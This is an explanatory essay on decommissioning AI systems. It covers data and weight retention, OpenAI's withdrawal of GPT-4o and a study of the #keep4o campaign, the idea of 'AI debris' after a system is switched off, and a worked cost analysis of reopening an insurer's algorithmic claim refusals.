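Medical files and bank details shouldn't stay in the archive forever. The insurer can set a deletion date based on how long a customer may appeal or sue, restrict access until then, and keep records of open cases longer. It can immediately delete convenience copies, such as test data on a programmer's laptop.

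OMB requires US agencies to list a retired AI use in one more annual inventory, after which they may leave it out. Someone who learns two years later that AI may have affected a decision would have to find an old inventory. Keeping retired uses on a permanent public list would cost very little.

### Preserving or deleting the weights

An organisation that owns its model also has to decide what to do with the weights. Storing them is cheap, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping the software and hardware to run the model, and protecting it from theft, costs much more.

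If a model is archived, investigators can test it for faults that nobody knew about while it was in use. If customers discover in 2028 that the insurer's model rejected claims from certain postcodes, experts could send it pairs of claims that differ only in the postcode. The written decisions alone might never show whether the postcode caused the rejections. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, but a customer who rented one can't count on being allowed to run it again.

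The case for deleting a model is strongest when the model is a product of wrongdoing. The FTC has ordered some companies to delete both the data they had no right to use and the models built from it. A company that kept such a model would keep most of the benefit of breaking the rules. Keeping a model can also threaten privacy, since Vought warns agencies that models can reveal sensitive details of the data used to develop them.

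A surviving model may also return under another name. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, but its maker continued to sell it to other cities. A month later the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 another police technology company acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the software, according to Johnson and colleagues.

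A company could delete its own copies of a withdrawn model immediately while an independent body kept a sealed copy for investigators and deleted it once all appeals had ended. This would reduce the conflict between deleting the model and preserving evidence. It would not be acceptable for a model trained on stolen medical records, because even a sealed copy prolongs the original harm. But if a model was trained lawfully and made bad decisions, deleting every copy on the first day may destroy the best evidence available to the people it harmed.

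### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Users may still care about a model that its vendor considers obsolete, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the withdrawal of the model, which had been the default in ChatGPT for 451 days from 13 May 2024. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but soon restored it after users objected. OpenAI later acknowledged that some people had needed more time to move their work and preferred the old model's conversational style.

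The restored service differed slightly from the old one. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

Even 0.1% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be 500,000 people. OpenAI also had a reason to want some of them to move to GPT-5, which it had described as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. The company therefore regarded part of what users valued in GPT-4o as a fault.

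Developers lost GPT-4o on a different schedule. On 17 February, OpenAI withdrew the developer version that followed ChatGPT's updates. OpenAI had said it planned to bring those improvements to a fixed version, but by August 2026 it had not released one, and the latest fixed version dated from November 2024. Developers could therefore no longer get the GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had known in its last year.

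#### The Keep4o posts

Wu collected 61,846 posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the 57,419 posts whose meaning was clear enough. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and a post could count under two reasons:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and emotional connection | 37% |
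| Style and quality of the answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Public value and ethics | 25% |
| Help with personal or professional tasks, and shared history | 11% |

Another 11,323 posts contained a demand but no reason for it. In 46% of all posts with a demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. They wanted access to GPT-4o in 42%, a fairer transition in about 12%, and compensation or similar redress in 1%. Wu concludes that a technically better successor may not adequately replace the old model for the people who use it.

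That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages describe an online campaign, not GPT-4o's users in general. People who had happily moved to GPT-5 had little reason to post under that hashtag. The accounts also averaged almost ten posts each, so a few very active people may have heavily influenced the percentages. Wu finds it telling that only 2% of posts were mainly about alternatives, but people looking for alternatives probably discussed them elsewhere.

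The sorting is also provisional. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, and has so far checked only how it sorted the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts. One person and five models agreed moderately well on the main categories. Nobody has yet checked the demands in the same way, so the order of the 46% and 42% figures could reverse.

The insurer's claims staff are the equivalent of these users. An average test score will not show that one team could read the old system's summaries quickly. Surveying everyone who uses the system, not only those who complain, before it is switched off would reveal such losses in time for the insurer to act on them.

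### What remains after the switch-off

Withdrawing a system does not correct its past decisions. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied where a system had been in use, the owner did not reconsider its decisions. Employers did not look again at the CVs their software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations. But British exam boards withdrew all the grades an algorithm had assigned in place of A-level exams and used teachers' assessments instead, and a settlement in Idaho guaranteed people their earlier care budgets.

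The old system's influence can also continue in records and habits. Frimpong calls all of this "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds, each with a question for an auditor. Applied to the insurer, they look like this:

| What remains | Question to ask | Possible example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated data | Do current records still contain the old system's classifications? | A "suspected fraud" mark on a customer's file |
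| Old procedures | Do staff still work as if its outputs existed? | A form with a compulsory box for the confidence score |
| Lost skills | Could staff do the work without it? | New employees who have never decided a windscreen claim |
| Unremedied harm | Do particular people still suffer from its decisions? | Customers who gave up after a wrongful refusal |
| Distrust | Do outsiders doubt the organisation even if the system never affected them? | Customers who expect any refusal to be automatic |
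| Unclear responsibility | Can the organisation name who must put things right? | No manager in charge of old refusals |

Copied scores are probably the easiest of these to overlook. If the fraud team saved a list of customers with low scores, that list will remain after the claims system is deleted. The insurer should search for such copies and remove them or record where they came from, particularly before anyone trains a new model on the files. Staff may also continue to distrust unregistered garages because the old system always treated them as suspect.

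*AI Debris* is mostly a proposal, and its evidence consists of two cases that other people investigated. In one, Amazon developed a program to rate job applicants, found that it marked down women, and abandoned it. Frimpong acknowledges that nobody has verified any lasting effect on Amazon's recruiting, so that effect is an inference.

The second case is much better documented. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. According to Frimpong, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, often demanding tens of thousands of euros. Authorities took children from their homes in more than 1,600 cases linked to the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021.

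Even here, it is hard to separate the algorithm's role from that of the officials who demanded the money. Johnson and colleagues write that the government paid €30,000 to every family falsely accused, but Frimpong cites 2021 government reports that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received anything. Both could be true if the rest were paid later.

Frimpong also proposes a 13-step protocol for withdrawals, which starts by defining what triggers one and ends by recording the lessons. In between, an organisation would preserve the system's decisions, look for contaminated data, give people a way to seek redress and name an officer responsible for the remaining risks. *AI Debris* reports no trial of the protocol. Frimpong admits that organisations following it would produce the evidence most likely to be used against them, and doubts that many would do so voluntarily. Regulators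 or large customers would have to demand it, with some legal protection for honest reports, as in aviation.

#### Whether to reopen old refusals

The insurer can work out what redress would cost. Its old system refused 100 claims a month because an unregistered garage had done the repair, and 90 of those customers never appealed. Over two years, that makes 2,160 unappealed refusals. If the insurer investigates a random sample of them and finds that 60% were wrong, it owes money to about 1,300 people.

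Investigating all 2,160 claims would take two hours each, which costs £320 at the rate the insurer pays for reviews, or about £690,000 in total. The insurer could instead pay every claim without investigating. If the claims average £600, it would spend about £520,000 on the roughly 860 claims (40%) that it had rightly refused. Paying everyone would then be cheaper, and customers would get their money sooner. The two options cost the same when the average claim is £800, because 40% of £800 is £320.

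The insurer might pay all refused claims below £800 and investigate the larger ones, except where it already has specific evidence of fraud. It needs the customers' addresses and the original claims to do this, so it has to decide about redress before it deletes the old system's data.
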